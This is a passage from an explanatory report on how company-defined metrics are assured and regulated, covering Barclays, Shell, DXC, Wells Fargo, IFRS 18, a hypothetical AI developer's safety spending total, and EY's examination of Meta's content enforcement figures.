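
KPMG's check of the definition itself was more limited. When planning its work, KPMG assessed whether the criteria were suitable for its limited assurance engagement, as the standards require. It gives no assurance that the definition suits any other purpose, that the targets in individual sustainability-linked loan agreements are demanding enough, or that a deal still qualified after its first day.

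A subsidiary can take its definition from its parent. Hang Seng Bank's *Assurance report* describes another limited assurance engagement, in which the practitioner compared the criteria used by the bank, HSBC's Hong Kong subsidiary, with the HSBC data dictionary dated December 2023. The practitioner also compared information about the underlying transactions with internal and external evidence. Comparing the criteria with the parent's dictionary can show that the subsidiary followed the group's definition, but not that the definition is a good one.

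### Making the criteria available

The AUASB lists four things the practitioner may consider when deciding whether the intended users will have access to the criteria: whether the criteria are in writing, are detailed enough, are clear enough, and identify the version the company applied.

The company can publish its criteria separately or include them with the information they explain. It can also rely on general understanding for some matters, such as how to measure time in hours and minutes. The IAASB gives the example of greenhouse gas emissions, where a company that follows the Greenhouse Gas Protocol may not need to repeat the methods because it can refer to a public and widely used standard. Readers may then expect the company to have applied every part of the standard relevant to its business. "Sustainable finance" has no commonly understood meaning, so a bank has to provide its own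 definition.

A company that keeps its criteria on a website should refer to them as they stood on a particular date. Otherwise it could revise the page later, leaving last year's figure next to this year's definition. Barclays identifies version 4.1 of its sustainable finance framework as the one it used for 2024. This matters because KPMG accepts no responsibility for changes to Barclays' website after the date of KPMG's report. HSBC's *ESG reporting centre* lists the bank's 2025 data dictionary alongside its 2025 annual report, which makes it easy to match the two.

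Barclays' transition framework is less satisfactory on this point. The bank's sustainability committee and team can approve new types of eligible activity during the year, and deals in those activities count from the date of approval. Barclays does not intend to publish an update each time, but will normally add the new activities in the next version of the document. If the committee approved an activity in June and the next version appeared the following February, Barclays could be counting deals that its published list doesn't cover for eight months.

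This might be harmless if the revised list comes out before or with the annual figure. If the figure comes out first, readers won't have the complete criteria, and a practitioner would have to ask Barclays to publish the additions. A company can avoid the problem by printing a dated list of additions next to the total.

A company generally doesn't have to explain how it arrived at its definition, but the IAASB suggests that practitioners encourage companies to do so. Some reporting frameworks require part of this explanation. For example, the Global Reporting Initiative, which publishes widely used sustainability standards, requires companies to describe how they consulted interested parties.

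Sometimes a company has suitable criteria but refuses to publish them. If the practitioner has already accepted the work and can't legally withdraw, they may need to set out the criteria in the assurance report.

### When the definition changes

A company may change its definition, and sometimes it should. In the first few years of reporting, companies often find better data or discover that their original method was crude. The IAASB accepts such changes if the company has a reasonable basis for them and explains them adequately. The company may need stronger reasons and a fuller explanation once its reporting is well established.

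The IAASB describes an organisation that runs hygiene training and reports how many people it reaches. In its first year, it multiplied the number of people enrolled by the average family size in the latest census. Later it recorded who finished the course, who had attended before, and how many people at home each participant had talked to about it. It could then stop counting dropouts and repeat attendees, and replace the census average with participants' own answers.

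Suppose 1,000 people enrolled each year and the average family had four members. The first method gives a reach of 4,000. If 700 people finished the course for the first time and each passed the lessons on to two others, the second method gives 2,100. Switching methods cuts the published figure by almost half, although the programme hasn't changed. Without an explanation, readers would think the organisation was doing much worse. An organisation would be more tempted to make a change that raised the figure, and readers would need an explanation just as much.

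In the year a company changes its rules, readers may expect it to disclose what it changed, why, and how much difference the change made. The best way to show the difference is usually to restate the previous year's figure by recalculating it under the new rules. In the hygiene example, this may be impossible because nobody recorded the dropouts in the first year. The IAASB calls for restatement only where possible, and accepts that a temporary loss of comparability may be worthwhile if the change makes the metric more relevant in the longer term.

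Barclays gives one clear explanation of this kind. In 2024 it added an estimate of emissions from employees' commuting, which came to 92,800 tonnes. That is more than the 84,800 tonnes it reported, under one of two standard methods, for the electricity, steam and cooling it bought. Barclays tells readers that the wider coverage will have raised its emissions per employee.

Barclays' approach to sustainable finance is harder to follow over time. If the bank finds a qualifying deal from an earlier year, or a past deal changes, it adjusts the current year's total and leaves earlier years alone. New versions of the definition don't change past years either. The bank issued version 4.1 in 2024, 4.2 in 2025 and 5.0 in 2026, so the cumulative total for 2030 will combine years measured under different rules.

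In Version 5.0, Barclays began counting advice on mergers and acquisitions, along with some types of financing that had not counted before. It also stopped counting the eligible share of general-purpose deals with clients whose business was between 50% and 90% eligible. A $100 million general-purpose loan to a client whose business is 80% eligible could previously have added $80 million to the total, but now adds nothing.

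The timing gives readers a reason to examine the change in definition. Barclays had counted $260.7 billion by the end of 2025, so it needs another $739.3 billion in five years. That is about $148 billion a year, 50% more than it added in 2025. A broader definition would make the target easier to reach, but this doesn't show that Barclays changed the definition for that reason, and the stricter rule for general-purpose deals has the opposite effect.

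Barclays has published a list of the changes, but the list doesn't show how much each one affects the total. The bank could solve most of the problem by reporting merger advice and the newly eligible products on a separate line in 2026, or by recalculating 2025 under version 5.0. Readers could then tell how much of any increase came from new business and how much from the new definition.

### The European rules

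The European Union's sustainability reporting standards, in the version the European Commission adopted in 2023, require a company that reports a metric of its own to give it a clear and precise name and description. The company must also disclose its methods and their limitations, its significant assumptions, and whether any outside body other than the assurance provider has validated the measurement. Amounts of money must be in the currency of the company's financial statements.

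The company should also consider whether the metric involves so many assumptions and unknowns that it becomes arbitrary. The European Union has since moved to shorten and simplify these standards, so a company has to check which version applies to its reporting year. Even the 2023 version largely lets a company decide what its own definition covers. For example, a bank would have to explain what it meant by transition finance, but could decide for itself whether to include blue hydrogen.

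### Shell's "Renewables and Energy Solutions"

Energy companies face the same difficulty when they report how much they invest in low-carbon energy. In 2021 Shell spent $2.4 billion, or 12% of its $19.7 billion capital expenditure, on a division named Renewables and Energy Solutions.

Besides generating wind and solar power, the division traded natural gas and electricity and supplied them to customers, produced hydrogen, developed carbon capture projects, traded carbon credits and charged electric vehicles. Shell listed these activities in its reports to investors, and in 2022 began reporting them separately from its Integrated Gas division.

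Global Witness, a campaign group that also owned Shell shares, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 February 2023. Its *Complaint requesting an investigation into apparent greenwashing by Shell plc* (2023) argued that the division's name and contents could mislead investors about how much Shell was spending on renewable energy. It pointed out that the New York Times had described Shell's plan to invest $2 billion to $3 billion a year in the division as spending on renewable energy and clean power facilities.

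Global Witness found a narrower figure in Shell's disclosures under the EU Taxonomy, the European Union's classification of environmentally sustainable activities. These showed $288 million of capital expenditure on solar power, wind power, and the installation and repair of renewable energy equipment.

| Spending counted, 2021 | Amount | Share of $19.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Renewables and Energy Solutions division | $2.4 billion | 12.2% |
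| Solar, wind and renewable equipment, from Shell's EU Taxonomy disclosures | $288 million | 1.5% |

Both percentages are arithmetically correct, but an investor can't tell from either one how much the division spent on gas. The difference between the two amounts, about $2.1 billion, includes gas as well as hydrogen, carbon capture and other activities that some investors would want to count. In its annual report, Shell objected that the Taxonomy disclosures gave an incomplete picture of its low-carbon activities because they left out trading, joint ventures and spending on early-stage businesses.

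That is a serious objection to the 1.5%. If Shell held a wind farm through a joint venture, for example, its spending there might not appear in the $288 million. Global Witness also divided an amount prepared under the EU's rules by a total prepared under Shell's own. So the 1.5% is better read as the share Global Witness could identify than as a measure of everything Shell spent on renewables.

But Global Witness reasonably answered that Shell could publish a fuller breakdown of its own if it considered the Taxonomy figure too narrow. Only Shell had the records to do this. Global Witness tried to estimate the missing spending on renewable electricity trading but could not.

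The complaint contrasted Shell with BP, which also combined gas and low-carbon energy in one division but named it "gas & low carbon energy" and reported spending on each separately. In 2021, BP reported spending $3.18 billion on gas and $1.56 billion on low-carbon energy. An investor who disagreed with what BP counted as low-carbon energy could at least exclude the gas. Global Witness also cited a 2022 study of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell, which found that none of the four published its clean energy investment consistently enough for readers to track it from year to year.

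The group also made a technical argument based on international accounting standards, under which a company should divide its business for reporting in much the way its managers do. Global Witness noted that Shell had put one executive in charge of renewable generation and another in charge of a portfolio dominated by gas and trading, and it asked the SEC to examine whether the two businesses belonged in a single segment. This argument depended on how Shell's chief executive received and used information inside the company, which Global Witness could not see.

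Shell replied that it was "confident that its financial disclosures are fully compliant" with the SEC's and other requirements, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. The SEC declined to comment. The complaint did not establish that Shell had broken any rule, since the SEC's enforcement staff can investigate a complaint or decide not to pursue it. Because Shell's reply was about compliance, an investor could not learn from it how much of the $2.4 billion went to wind and solar.

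Shell reported the $2.4 billion as "cash capital expenditure" in *Business and property*, a narrative part of its annual report. Shell classes that measure as non-GAAP, meaning that it departs from the accounting standards. An auditor's opinion on financial statements does not ordinarily cover the narrative around them. Shell also disclosed that some companies in the division did not yet fully comply with its internal control framework, which an assurance practitioner would have wanted to examine before accepting the figure.

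But assurance on the amount alone would not have resolved the dispute, because Global Witness objected to the division's name and the missing breakdown. It did not dispute that Shell had spent $2.4 billion on the division. A practitioner could have confirmed the amount, and the New York Times could still have described it as spending on clean energy. Under the tests for company-written criteria, the practitioner would also have had to ask whether the name was likely to mislead investors, and whether investors could make decisions without knowing how much of the money went to gas.

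## Self-defined financial measures and the rules that discipline them

Shell's investment figure departed from the accounting standards, and regulators have long dealt with such figures. The most common is a company's own version of profit. Suppose a company makes $100 million before tax under the accounting rules, after spending $30 million on closing a factory. It may also report an "adjusted profit" of $130 million, which leaves out the cost of the closure. An investor who expects no more closures may find the $130 million a better guide to next year's profit. But if the company closes a factory most years, the adjusted figure overstates what it usually earns.

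Regulators in the United States and Europe generally allow companies to report self-defined financial measures if they explain them and show how they differ from the official figure. An investor who disagrees with an adjustment can then reverse it.

### Regulation G and Item 10(e)

In the United States, the official figures follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). A non-GAAP measure differs from the nearest GAAP measure by including or leaving out certain amounts. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress called for rules on such measures, and the SEC adopted Regulation G in response in 2003.

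Regulation G applies whenever a public company discloses a material non-GAAP measure, whether in a press release, a presentation or a call with investors. The company must give the most directly comparable GAAP measure and a reconciliation, which is a schedule of the differences between the two. For the factory closure, the reconciliation would be a single line of $30 million. The company must not publish a measure that is misleading when read with the information around it.

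Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K adds requirements for documents that companies file with the SEC, such as annual reports. The company must present the GAAP measure with equal or greater prominence, so it can't put the $130 million in the headline and the $100 million only on a later page. It must also say why managers believe the measure is useful to investors and, if material, what else they use it for. The same requirements apply to the earnings releases that companies furnish to the SEC.

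A company can't exclude a cost from a performance measure by calling it non-recurring, infrequent or unusual if a similar cost arose in the past two years or is reasonably likely to arise in the next two. The SEC's staff reads this as a rule about how the cost is described, so a company that closes a factory every year could still exclude the $30 million closure cost under another name, as long as the result wasn't misleading. But the staff also warns that a measure may mislead if it excludes normal, recurring cash operating costs.

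The staff is wary of measures that replace GAAP's methods with the company's own. Suppose a software company sells a one-year subscription for $12 million on 1 July. Under GAAP, the company would normally spread the revenue over the year of service and record $6 million by the end of December. A measure that counted the full $12 million when the company billed the customer could be misleading. The staff considers some measures so misleading that even a detailed explanation of every adjustment would not fix them. These interpretations are not binding rules, but companies know that the same staff reviews their filings.

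### Metrics with no official counterpart

Regulation G does not cover operating statistics such as the number of subscribers or sales per square foot. These usually have no GAAP figure to be reconciled to, much like Barclays' sustainable finance total.

In January 2020, the SEC issued guidance on using these metrics in management's discussion and analysis, the part of the annual report where managers explain the company's results. The SEC generally expects a company that uses a metric there to define it clearly, describe the calculation, and say why the metric is useful to investors and how managers use it to run the business. The company may also need to disclose important estimates and assumptions.

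Companies can also change how they define these metrics. A social media company might start counting people who only receive a notification as "daily active users". The SEC tells companies that make such a change to consider disclosing what changed, why, and how it affected the figures. They may also have to recalculate figures for earlier years.

This is close to what a basis of preparation contains. The guidance also reminds companies to keep effective controls over how they produce and disclose their metrics, but it does not require an outside check.

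### What the audit leaves out

Item 10(e) forbids American companies to put non-GAAP measures in the financial statements or the notes to them, so these measures normally fall outside the audit.

Under American auditing standards, the auditor reads the rest of the annual report and considers whether anything in it is materially inconsistent with the audited statements. If the company's reconciliation started from a profit of $110 million but the statements showed $100 million, the auditor should notice. But the auditor has no duty to verify the rest of the report. They may well have tested the $30 million as an expense without asking whether all of it arose from closing the factory, because the answer doesn't affect the $100 million profit.

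### DXC Technology's "integration" costs

An SEC case involving DXC Technology, an American IT services company, shows how a company can misclassify its costs. DXC was formed in 2017 when Computer Sciences Corporation merged with a services business of Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Its non-GAAP net income excluded costs it called "transaction, separation and integration-related", which investors could reasonably take to be the costs of combining the businesses.

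In a March 2023 order, the SEC found that between 2018 and early 2020 DXC had placed tens of millions of dollars of other expenses in this category. That made its non-GAAP net income higher than it would have been under DXC's own description. The SEC found that DXC had been negligent. The company had no written policy on non-GAAP measures and relied on informal procedures to decide which costs belonged in the category. Without admitting or denying the findings, DXC paid an $8 million penalty and agreed to adopt a policy and proper controls.

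A duty to publish a detailed definition would probably have exposed the missing policy. To write one, DXC would have had to decide how closely a cost must be connected to a merger and for how many years after the merger it could count. If the published text had left these points open, an analyst could have asked about them.

An outsider could not have told from the definition that particular costs were in the wrong category. Suppose a reconciliation lists $100 million of integration costs, of which $30 million are ordinary running costs. A sceptical investor can put the whole $100 million back into expenses, but can't identify the $30 million. To do that, someone has to compare individual invoices and staff costs with the definition, as a practitioner would in an assurance engagement.

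### Wells Fargo's "cross-sell"

Wells Fargo's metric had no GAAP counterpart. The bank told investors that it grew by selling more products to existing customers, which it called cross-selling. It measured success by the average number of products per household, and for years reported a figure of around six.

In February 2020, about three weeks after issuing its guidance on performance indicators, the SEC found that Wells Fargo had misled investors about this metric between 2012 and 2016. The bank had said its strategy was to meet customers' financial needs, but the figure included accounts and services that customers did not use, need or authorise. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened many of them. Wells Fargo paid $500 million to settle with the SEC, part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered Department of Justice investigations.

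Suppose a bank has 1,000 customer households and 6,000 open accounts, or 6.0 per household. If customers have never used 600 of those accounts, excluding them gives 5.4 per household. A good definition would specify whether unused accounts count. An investor who read "all open accounts, whether or not the customer has used them" would know that 6.0 was a poor measure of customers' interest in the bank's products, and could ask for the figure that excludes unused accounts.

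Suppose that employees opened 200 of the 600 unused accounts without the customers' consent. No bank would write in its definition that it counts such accounts, so publishing the definition would not reveal them. A practitioner who only recalculated the metric from the bank's own records would also get 6.0, since the accounts were open. The practitioner would need evidence from outside the sales system, for example from contacting customers or reading complaints. An account that a customer reluctantly agreed to and then used once or twice would be even harder to detect.

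### The new note under IFRS 18

Most large economies outside the United States require or permit listed companies to use IFRS Accounting Standards, which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes. Unlike the SEC, the board is bringing some self-defined measures into the notes to the financial statements, through its new standard, IFRS 18. These measures will generally be subject to audit, according to *A closer look at IFRS 18* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm EY. The standard applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2027, and companies must restate the previous year's figures for comparison.

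IFRS 18 calls these figures management-defined performance measures. Such a measure is a subtotal of income and expenses that a company uses in public communications outside its financial statements to communicate management's view of an aspect of the whole company's financial performance. The definition excludes subtotals that IFRS standards specifically require, such as operating profit, and a few other familiar ones, such as gross profit.

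Public communications include press releases, investor presentations and management's commentary on the results. They exclude speech, transcripts of speech and social media posts, which the board left out because companies would find them hard to monitor. The rule therefore does not cover an adjusted profit that a chief executive mentions only in interviews.

The same rule applies to private companies that use IFRS. *IFRIC Update June 2026* (2026) sets out the IFRS Interpretations Committee's tentative view that confidential presentations to a small number of identifiable investors are not public communications. The companion staff paper, *Management-defined Performance Measures* (2026), explains that the board deliberately left the term undefined, partly because other standards also use the word "public".

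The standard presumes that any subtotal a company uses publicly communicates management's view. To rebut this presumption, the company needs reasonable and supportable evidence that the subtotal does not communicate that view and that the company had another reason for publishing it. For example, the company might show that a regulator requires the figure and that managers neither use it internally nor give it prominence.

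For each measure, the company must disclose:

- which aspect of performance the measure communicates, and why management believes it is useful;
- how the company calculates it;
- a reconciliation to the most directly comparable subtotal or total in IFRS;
- the effect of each reconciling item on income tax and on non-controlling interests, meaning the share of profit that belongs to outside shareholders in the company's subsidiaries;
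- how the company worked out the tax effect.

The company must put all this in a single note, with the previous year's figures. It must state there that the measures give management's view and may not be comparable with similarly named measures at other companies. Each measure needs a clear label that doesn't mislead. If the company calculates a measure using accounting methods that differ from those in its financial statements, it must say so, and also say if IFRS would not permit those methods. A company that changes, adds or drops a measure must explain this and restate the comparative figures, unless restating them is impracticable.

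EY reproduces a sample note, based on the board's example, for an imaginary company called XYZ Group. The amounts are in thousands of currency units.

| | Amount | Income tax effect | Effect on non-controlling interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | 57,000 | | |
| Less: gains on selling property, plant and equipment | (1,800) | 297 | 0 |
| Add: impairment losses (falls in the value of assets) | 6,100 | 0 | 305 |
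| Add: restructuring expense | 3,800 | (589) | 161 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 65,100 | | |

XYZ's own measure is 14% higher than its operating profit. An investor who regards restructuring as a normal cost can subtract the 3,800 restructuring expense from the measure to get 61,300. The investor can then use the tax and non-controlling interest columns to work out the effect on the profit left for XYZ's shareholders. The expense reduced that profit by 3,050, which is 3,800 less 589 of tax relief and the 161 borne by outside shareholders.

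The sample also shows how broadly a company can define its categories. XYZ generally treats the cost of litigation over regulatory violations and employee claims as non-recurring, on the grounds that it has measures in place to prevent them. Many companies facing litigation could make the same argument. XYZ could not use the label under the American two-year test if it had incurred a similar cost the year before. IFRS 18 requires XYZ to explain what it means by non-recurring, so readers can decide whether they agree.

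### What the auditor has to check

The auditor must look for measures that the company has left out of the note, which means reading its press releases and investor presentations as well as its ledgers. *Reshaping performance* (2026), a statement from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), says that companies may need to involve their auditors early to keep the information inside and outside the accounts consistent. If a company has rebutted the presumption about management's view, the auditor needs to examine its evidence.

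The auditor also has to check the calculation, trace the reconciling items to the accounting records and test whether they fit the company's description. The audit would therefore cover an error like DXC's, at least if it was material. The auditor must check the labels and explanations too. For example, a subtotal called "operating profit before non-recurring expenses" must exclude all the expenses that the company identifies as non-recurring.

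Under IFRS 18, a measure only has to represent faithfully the aspect of performance it communicates. In its explanation of the standard, reprinted in the IFRS Foundation's *Management-defined Performance Measures* (2026), the board says that faithful representation does not show whether a measure is "good" or "bad". A practitioner can turn down an assurance engagement if the company's definition is unsuitable. IFRS 18 gives the auditor no equivalent reason to reject a measure, because a company that uses a qualifying measure publicly must disclose it.

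### Income that never existed

In 2026, the IFRS Interpretations Committee, which advises on how to apply the standards, received a question that bears on how much freedom management has to define its own measures. The question was about measures that include hypothetical income and expenses, which are amounts that a company has not recognised in its accounts and never will.

The IFRS Foundation paper gives three examples. A property company might report annualised rent, which is the last month's rent multiplied by twelve. If a building earned £100,000 a month from January to November and £120,000 in December, the company would recognise £1.22 million of rent for the year but report annualised rent of £1.44 million. A company that bought another business partway through the year might calculate its gross profit as if it had owned that business since January. The boldest is net profit without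 the effects of a major crisis, such as a pandemic. To calculate it, managers would remove some real costs and add sales they think the company would have made.

The person who submitted the question described several ways to read the standard. One is that hypothetical amounts are not income or expenses, because the events behind them did not happen. Another is that they are income or expenses, but a measure containing them can never faithfully represent a company's performance. A less strict reading would have companies assess each measure and include it only if it faithfully represented performance, regardless of what managers thought. The most permissive reading requires only that the measure communicate management's view.

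The IFRS Interpretations Committee tentatively took a view close to the last reading. It noted that the standard doesn't restrict how a company calculates its subtotal, because the board had feared that restrictions might exclude measures investors find useful. It also held that the words "an aspect of the financial performance" can't be separated from "management's view". The information therefore has to represent management's view faithfully, and a measure with hypothetical amounts can do that.

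Even so, managers must explain their terms clearly in the note and apply them completely, neutrally and without error. A company that removed the pandemic's costs but kept the extra sales it brought would have difficulty calling the result "profit excluding the pandemic". An auditor could challenge that label and test the assumptions behind the estimated sales, but would have no actual transactions to compare the estimate with.

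The committee took comments until 9 September 2026. The decision was still tentative and controversial in October, when Cooper (2026) reviewed it in *IFRS 18 MPMs* for readers who analyse company accounts. Critics think hypothetical measures are open to abuse and may confuse investors. Cooper accepts that some measures will be bad enough to ignore, but argues that restricting them as the critics want is neither possible nor desirable.

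Cooper's more useful point for investors is that "adjusted profit" can mean several different things. A company may remove a few expenses from official profit, which is what many people assume the term means. It may also split a single item, for example by keeping the investment return it expected and excluding the rest. It may apply a method that IFRS permits but the company did not choose, or treat a transaction as if it had met the conditions for special accounting treatment in time. It may use a method that IFRS forbids, such as counting lease costs when it pays them. It may also adjust for hypothetical events.

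The reconciliation always leads back to an IFRS figure, but it helps less as the adjustments become more speculative. An investor can check a restructuring expense against the accounts. If a company adds £50 million of sales it believes it lost to a pandemic, the investor can remove them but has little basis for deciding whether £20 million would have been fairer.

The SEC's staff would probably be less accommodating, given its view that disclosure can't always stop a measure from being misleading. National regulators can also object to measures under their own rules. EY notes that if a regulator stopped a company from using a measure in public, the measure would no longer meet the IFRS 18 definition, and the company would no longer have to disclose it in the note.

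### The European guidelines

Companies with securities on regulated markets in the European Union are also subject to ESMA's guidelines on alternative performance measures. ESMA confirmed in February 2026 that the guidelines will continue to apply in full alongside IFRS 18.

The guidelines cover more types of measure than IFRS 18, including ratios, net debt and cash flow measures, which are not subtotals of income and expenses. But they apply only to prospectuses and to what EU law calls regulated information, such as management reports and certain market announcements. A measure that appears only on a company's website might therefore come under IFRS 18 but not the guidelines.

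The guidelines and IFRS 18 also differ in timing, as ESMA's *Interaction of the APM Guidelines with IFRS 18* (2026) explains. If a company announces its adjusted profit in a regulated statement in February and publishes its accounts in March, IFRS 18 requires the reconciliation in March, with the accounts. The guidelines generally require the explanation in February, in the same document as the measure, although a company may sometimes refer readers to information it has already published.

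Like Item 10(e), ESMA's guidelines don't allow a company to give its own measure more prominence than the official ones. They also require a reconciliation, but it doesn't have to show the tax and non-controlling interest effects. ESMA considers that a company that follows the IFRS 18 rules on reconciliation will also satisfy the reconciliation rules in the guidelines.

### Why a safety spending total would not qualify

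An AI developer's total for safety spending would not be a management-defined performance measure. According to EY, paragraph B116 of IFRS 18 excludes subtotals made up only of income or only of expenses. A $500 million total of salaries, computing costs and research grants contains only expenses, so the standard does not require a note about it, however prominently the developer advertises it.

Presenting the figure differently would not usually make it qualify. Paragraph B116 also excludes financial ratios and non-financial measures, which rules out both safety spending as a share of revenue and a number of chip-hours. The numerator or denominator of a ratio can count as a measure in its own right, but here the numerator contains only expenses and the denominator only income, so neither would. A planned extension of the rules is unlikely to change this. RSM's *Documents issued during the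 quarter ended 31 December 2025* reports that the IASB tentatively decided to propose adding subtotals of "cash inflows and outflows", but a total of cash paid out for safety would contain no inflows.

The rules could cover safety spending in one case, when a company reports its profit before that spending. Suppose the same developer has an operating profit of $200 million and tells investors that it earned $700 million "before safety spending". The $700 million is a subtotal of income and expenses, so it could meet the definition. Safety spending would then appear in the reconciliation, and the developer would have to explain how it calculated the $500 million and show which lines of its income statement included it. But the developer could avoid this requirement by not publishing the $700 million figure.

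A developer might voluntarily add its safety total to the notes to its financial statements. EY advises caution about including other self-defined measures there, because everything in the statements must meet the requirement for fair presentation and some regulators do not accept such additions.

The other rules could apply more broadly. ESMA's guidelines cover more than subtotals that combine income and expenses, so they might apply to a safety total in euros published in a prospectus. In the United States, a total made up only of expenses already recorded under GAAP might count as a breakdown of an official figure. If the developer left out employees' share awards, or added the full price of chips that GAAP spreads over several years, the total would look more like a non-GAAP measure and might need a reconciliation. A public company that reported chip-hours in its management's discussion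 would have to consider the 2020 guidance.

But Regulation G applies only to companies that report to the SEC, and the European guidelines only to issuers of securities. A private developer that published a safety spending total on its research page would ordinarily fall outside both, and outside the IFRS 18 note requirement. General laws against misleading investors might still apply, but the number would be independently checked only if the developer chose to hire a practitioner.

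## How the practitioner checks the number, and what Meta's assessment left out

A practitioner assuring a company-defined metric has to turn its definition into tests. Suppose a social media platform reports removing 100,000 posts for hate speech between October and December. Its basis of preparation defines hate speech, explains what counts as one post, and dates each removal by the day the post came down. The practitioner has to check whether applying those rules gives a count of 100,000.

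### From the definition to the evidence

The platform may have left some removals out of its total. The practitioner can't find missing items by studying the total, so they start from a separate record, such as the log of everything moderators took down, and check that the hate speech removals in it were counted. To find items that don't belong, they pick posts from the total and trace them back to the log. This can reveal duplicates and posts that the platform never removed.

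The practitioner also reads the sampled posts and compares them with the platform's definition to check that they are in the right category. An advertisement for fake watches belongs under spam, even if a moderator recorded it as hate speech. This is often the hardest test, because two careful people may disagree about a post, and the practitioner may not know the language or the slang.

Recalculation is easier. The practitioner applies the published formula to the underlying records and compares the result with the reported figure. They also look closely at removals near the start and end of the period. A post removed in California at 8 p.m. on 31 December was removed in January by Dublin time, so the rules need to specify a time zone.

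Nobody can check 100,000 posts one by one, so the practitioner may also test the company's controls, the routines it uses to prevent and catch errors. For example, the platform might restrict who can edit the log and have a second team repeat the count. If these controls worked throughout the quarter, the practitioner needs less evidence from the posts themselves.

EY's audit of Google's app store, Google Play, under the Digital Services Act, a European Union law on online platforms, shows how much testing this can involve (Google, 2025). When EY relied on several controls, it typically tested 10% of occurrences, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 25. When it relied on a single control or only on direct tests, it took a larger sample, such as 60, or gathered other evidence. If one item in a sample of 25 failed and EY judged the failure to be random, it tested at least 15 more. If it judged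 the failure to be systematic, it stopped sampling and recorded non-compliance.

The sample sizes make sense given EY's threshold for a material error, which was generally 5%. If 5% of all items were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no errors about 28% of the time. A sample of 60 would contain none only about 5% of the time, so 60 clean items are fairly good evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. They are weak evidence about rarer errors. If one item in a thousand were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors about 94% of the time.

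### A correct sum of wrong labels

Rare errors can matter a lot when a metric measures something rare. Suppose the platform wants to estimate how often people see posts that break its rules. It takes a random sample of 10,000 views and asks reviewers to label each one as violating or harmless. Of these views, 10 actually show violating posts.

| Reviewers' mistakes | Views labelled violating | Reported rate |
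|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.10% |
| They miss half of the violating views | 5 | 0.05% |
| They wrongly flag 10 harmless views | 20 | 0.20% |

A practitioner who only adds up the labels and divides by 10,000 will confirm all three rates. In the last row, the reviewers labelled 99.9% of the views correctly, but the reported rate is double the true one.

To detect these mistakes, someone has to look at the posts again. Relabelling 60 randomly chosen views would be almost useless, since the sample would probably contain no violating views. The practitioner would do better to recheck every view that reviewers flagged, along with a large sample of the rest. That takes far more work than recalculating a percentage, and it needs people who understand the platform's rules.

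### What EY examined at Meta

Since May 2018, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published figures on the enforcement of its content rules, the Community Standards, in its Community Standards Enforcement Report. A Meta programme manager wrote in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* that "no company should grade its own homework" (Sarang, 2020). In August 2020 the company invited auditors to bid for an independent check of the figures.

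Meta chose EY, which examined the figures for the fourth quarter of 2021 and signed its report on 6 May 2022. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* contains EY's report, the company's own statement and the figures. There are five metrics, which Meta reports separately for up to 14 types of content. For hate speech on Facebook, they were:

| Metric | What it measures | October to December 2021 |
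|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Estimated share of content views that showed violating content | 0.02% to 0.03% |
| Content actioned | Pieces of content that Meta removed, covered with a warning or otherwise acted on | 17.4 million |
| Proactive rate | Share of that content that Meta found before users reported it | 95.9% |
| Appealed content | Pieces of content whose treatment people appealed | 769,800 |
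| Restored content | Pieces of content that Meta put back or uncovered | 293,000 |

Meta calculates prevalence with this formula:

Prevalence = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated views of all content

A prevalence of 0.02% to 0.03% means two or three of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. Meta estimates the rate for the platform by having people label a sample of views.

EY worked under the AICPA's attestation standards and gave reasonable assurance. In its opinion, Meta's assertion that it had calculated the metrics according to the specified criteria was "fairly stated, in all material respects". EY also gave an opinion on Meta's controls as of 31 December 2021. Meta had written the criteria for the metrics itself, but EY assessed the controls against an established framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) that many companies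 also use for financial reporting.

In *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, Sarang writes that EY inspected records, recalculated figures, looked for unexpected patterns and questioned staff. Meta gave EY access to dozens of employees. EY's work covered controls over the whole process, from collecting the data to publishing the figures.

As one of these controls, Meta (2022) computed each metric at least twice, once in its measurement systems and again with separate validation scripts. It investigated and corrected any difference above 0.1% before publication. For the 17.4 million pieces of hate speech, that means a difference of more than 17,400 pieces. This is a strict check on the arithmetic, but if both calculations start from the same labels, a wrong label will produce no difference between them.

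### What EY excluded

EY gave no assurance on Meta's enforcement policies or on its "identifying, labeling, or actioning of violating content". It therefore gave no opinion on whether Meta's definition of hate speech was sensible or whether moderators had applied it correctly. EY also excluded the rest of the enforcement report, such as Meta's explanations of the figures.

All five metrics depend on those labels. To keep them accurate when measuring prevalence, Meta says it has at least two people review every sampled view, and a third decides if they disagree. This should remove many careless mistakes. But if each reviewer independently mistook 1% of harmless views for hate speech, the majority would still be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, which is as high as the prevalence Meta reported. The real error rate may be much lower, since few people would mistake a holiday photo for hate speech,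 and missed violations would lower the estimate. Extra reviewers would not correct a misunderstanding of the rules that they all shared.

Meta's spam figures show that it can mislabel content on a large scale. During the quarter it acted on 1.2 billion pieces of Facebook content as spam and restored 54.1 million, although people had appealed only 21,600. Meta says it restores content mainly after a successful appeal or when it finds that it made a mistake, so it must have reversed nearly all these decisions without an appeal. Dividing the 54.1 million by the 1.2 billion wouldn't give a reliable error rate, because Meta may have removed some of the restored content in an earlier quarter and may never have noticed other mistakes.

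A post that Meta removed by mistake may or may not belong in "content actioned". Meta describes the metric as content it acted on that "violated our community standards", which would exclude the post. But if the metric measures how much moderation Meta did, the post belongs in the total. EY's exclusion of labelling fits only this broader interpretation. In practice, EY's opinion covers a count of what Meta treated as violating, rightly or wrongly.

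KPMG's work on Barclays' sustainable finance total covered classification, but EY's examination did not cover whether posts were classified correctly. The difference had practical reasons. A loan agreement usually states what the money is for, and there are far fewer loans than posts. Judging whether a joke in an unfamiliar dialect is hate speech takes knowledge that an accounting firm may not have.

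Still, the assessment excluded the part of the process in which Meta's judgement mattered most. EY disclosed this clearly in its report. Sarang did not mention it when announcing the results, but did promise that Meta would start measuring and reporting the accuracy of its enforcement decisions.

### Which criteria did EY use?

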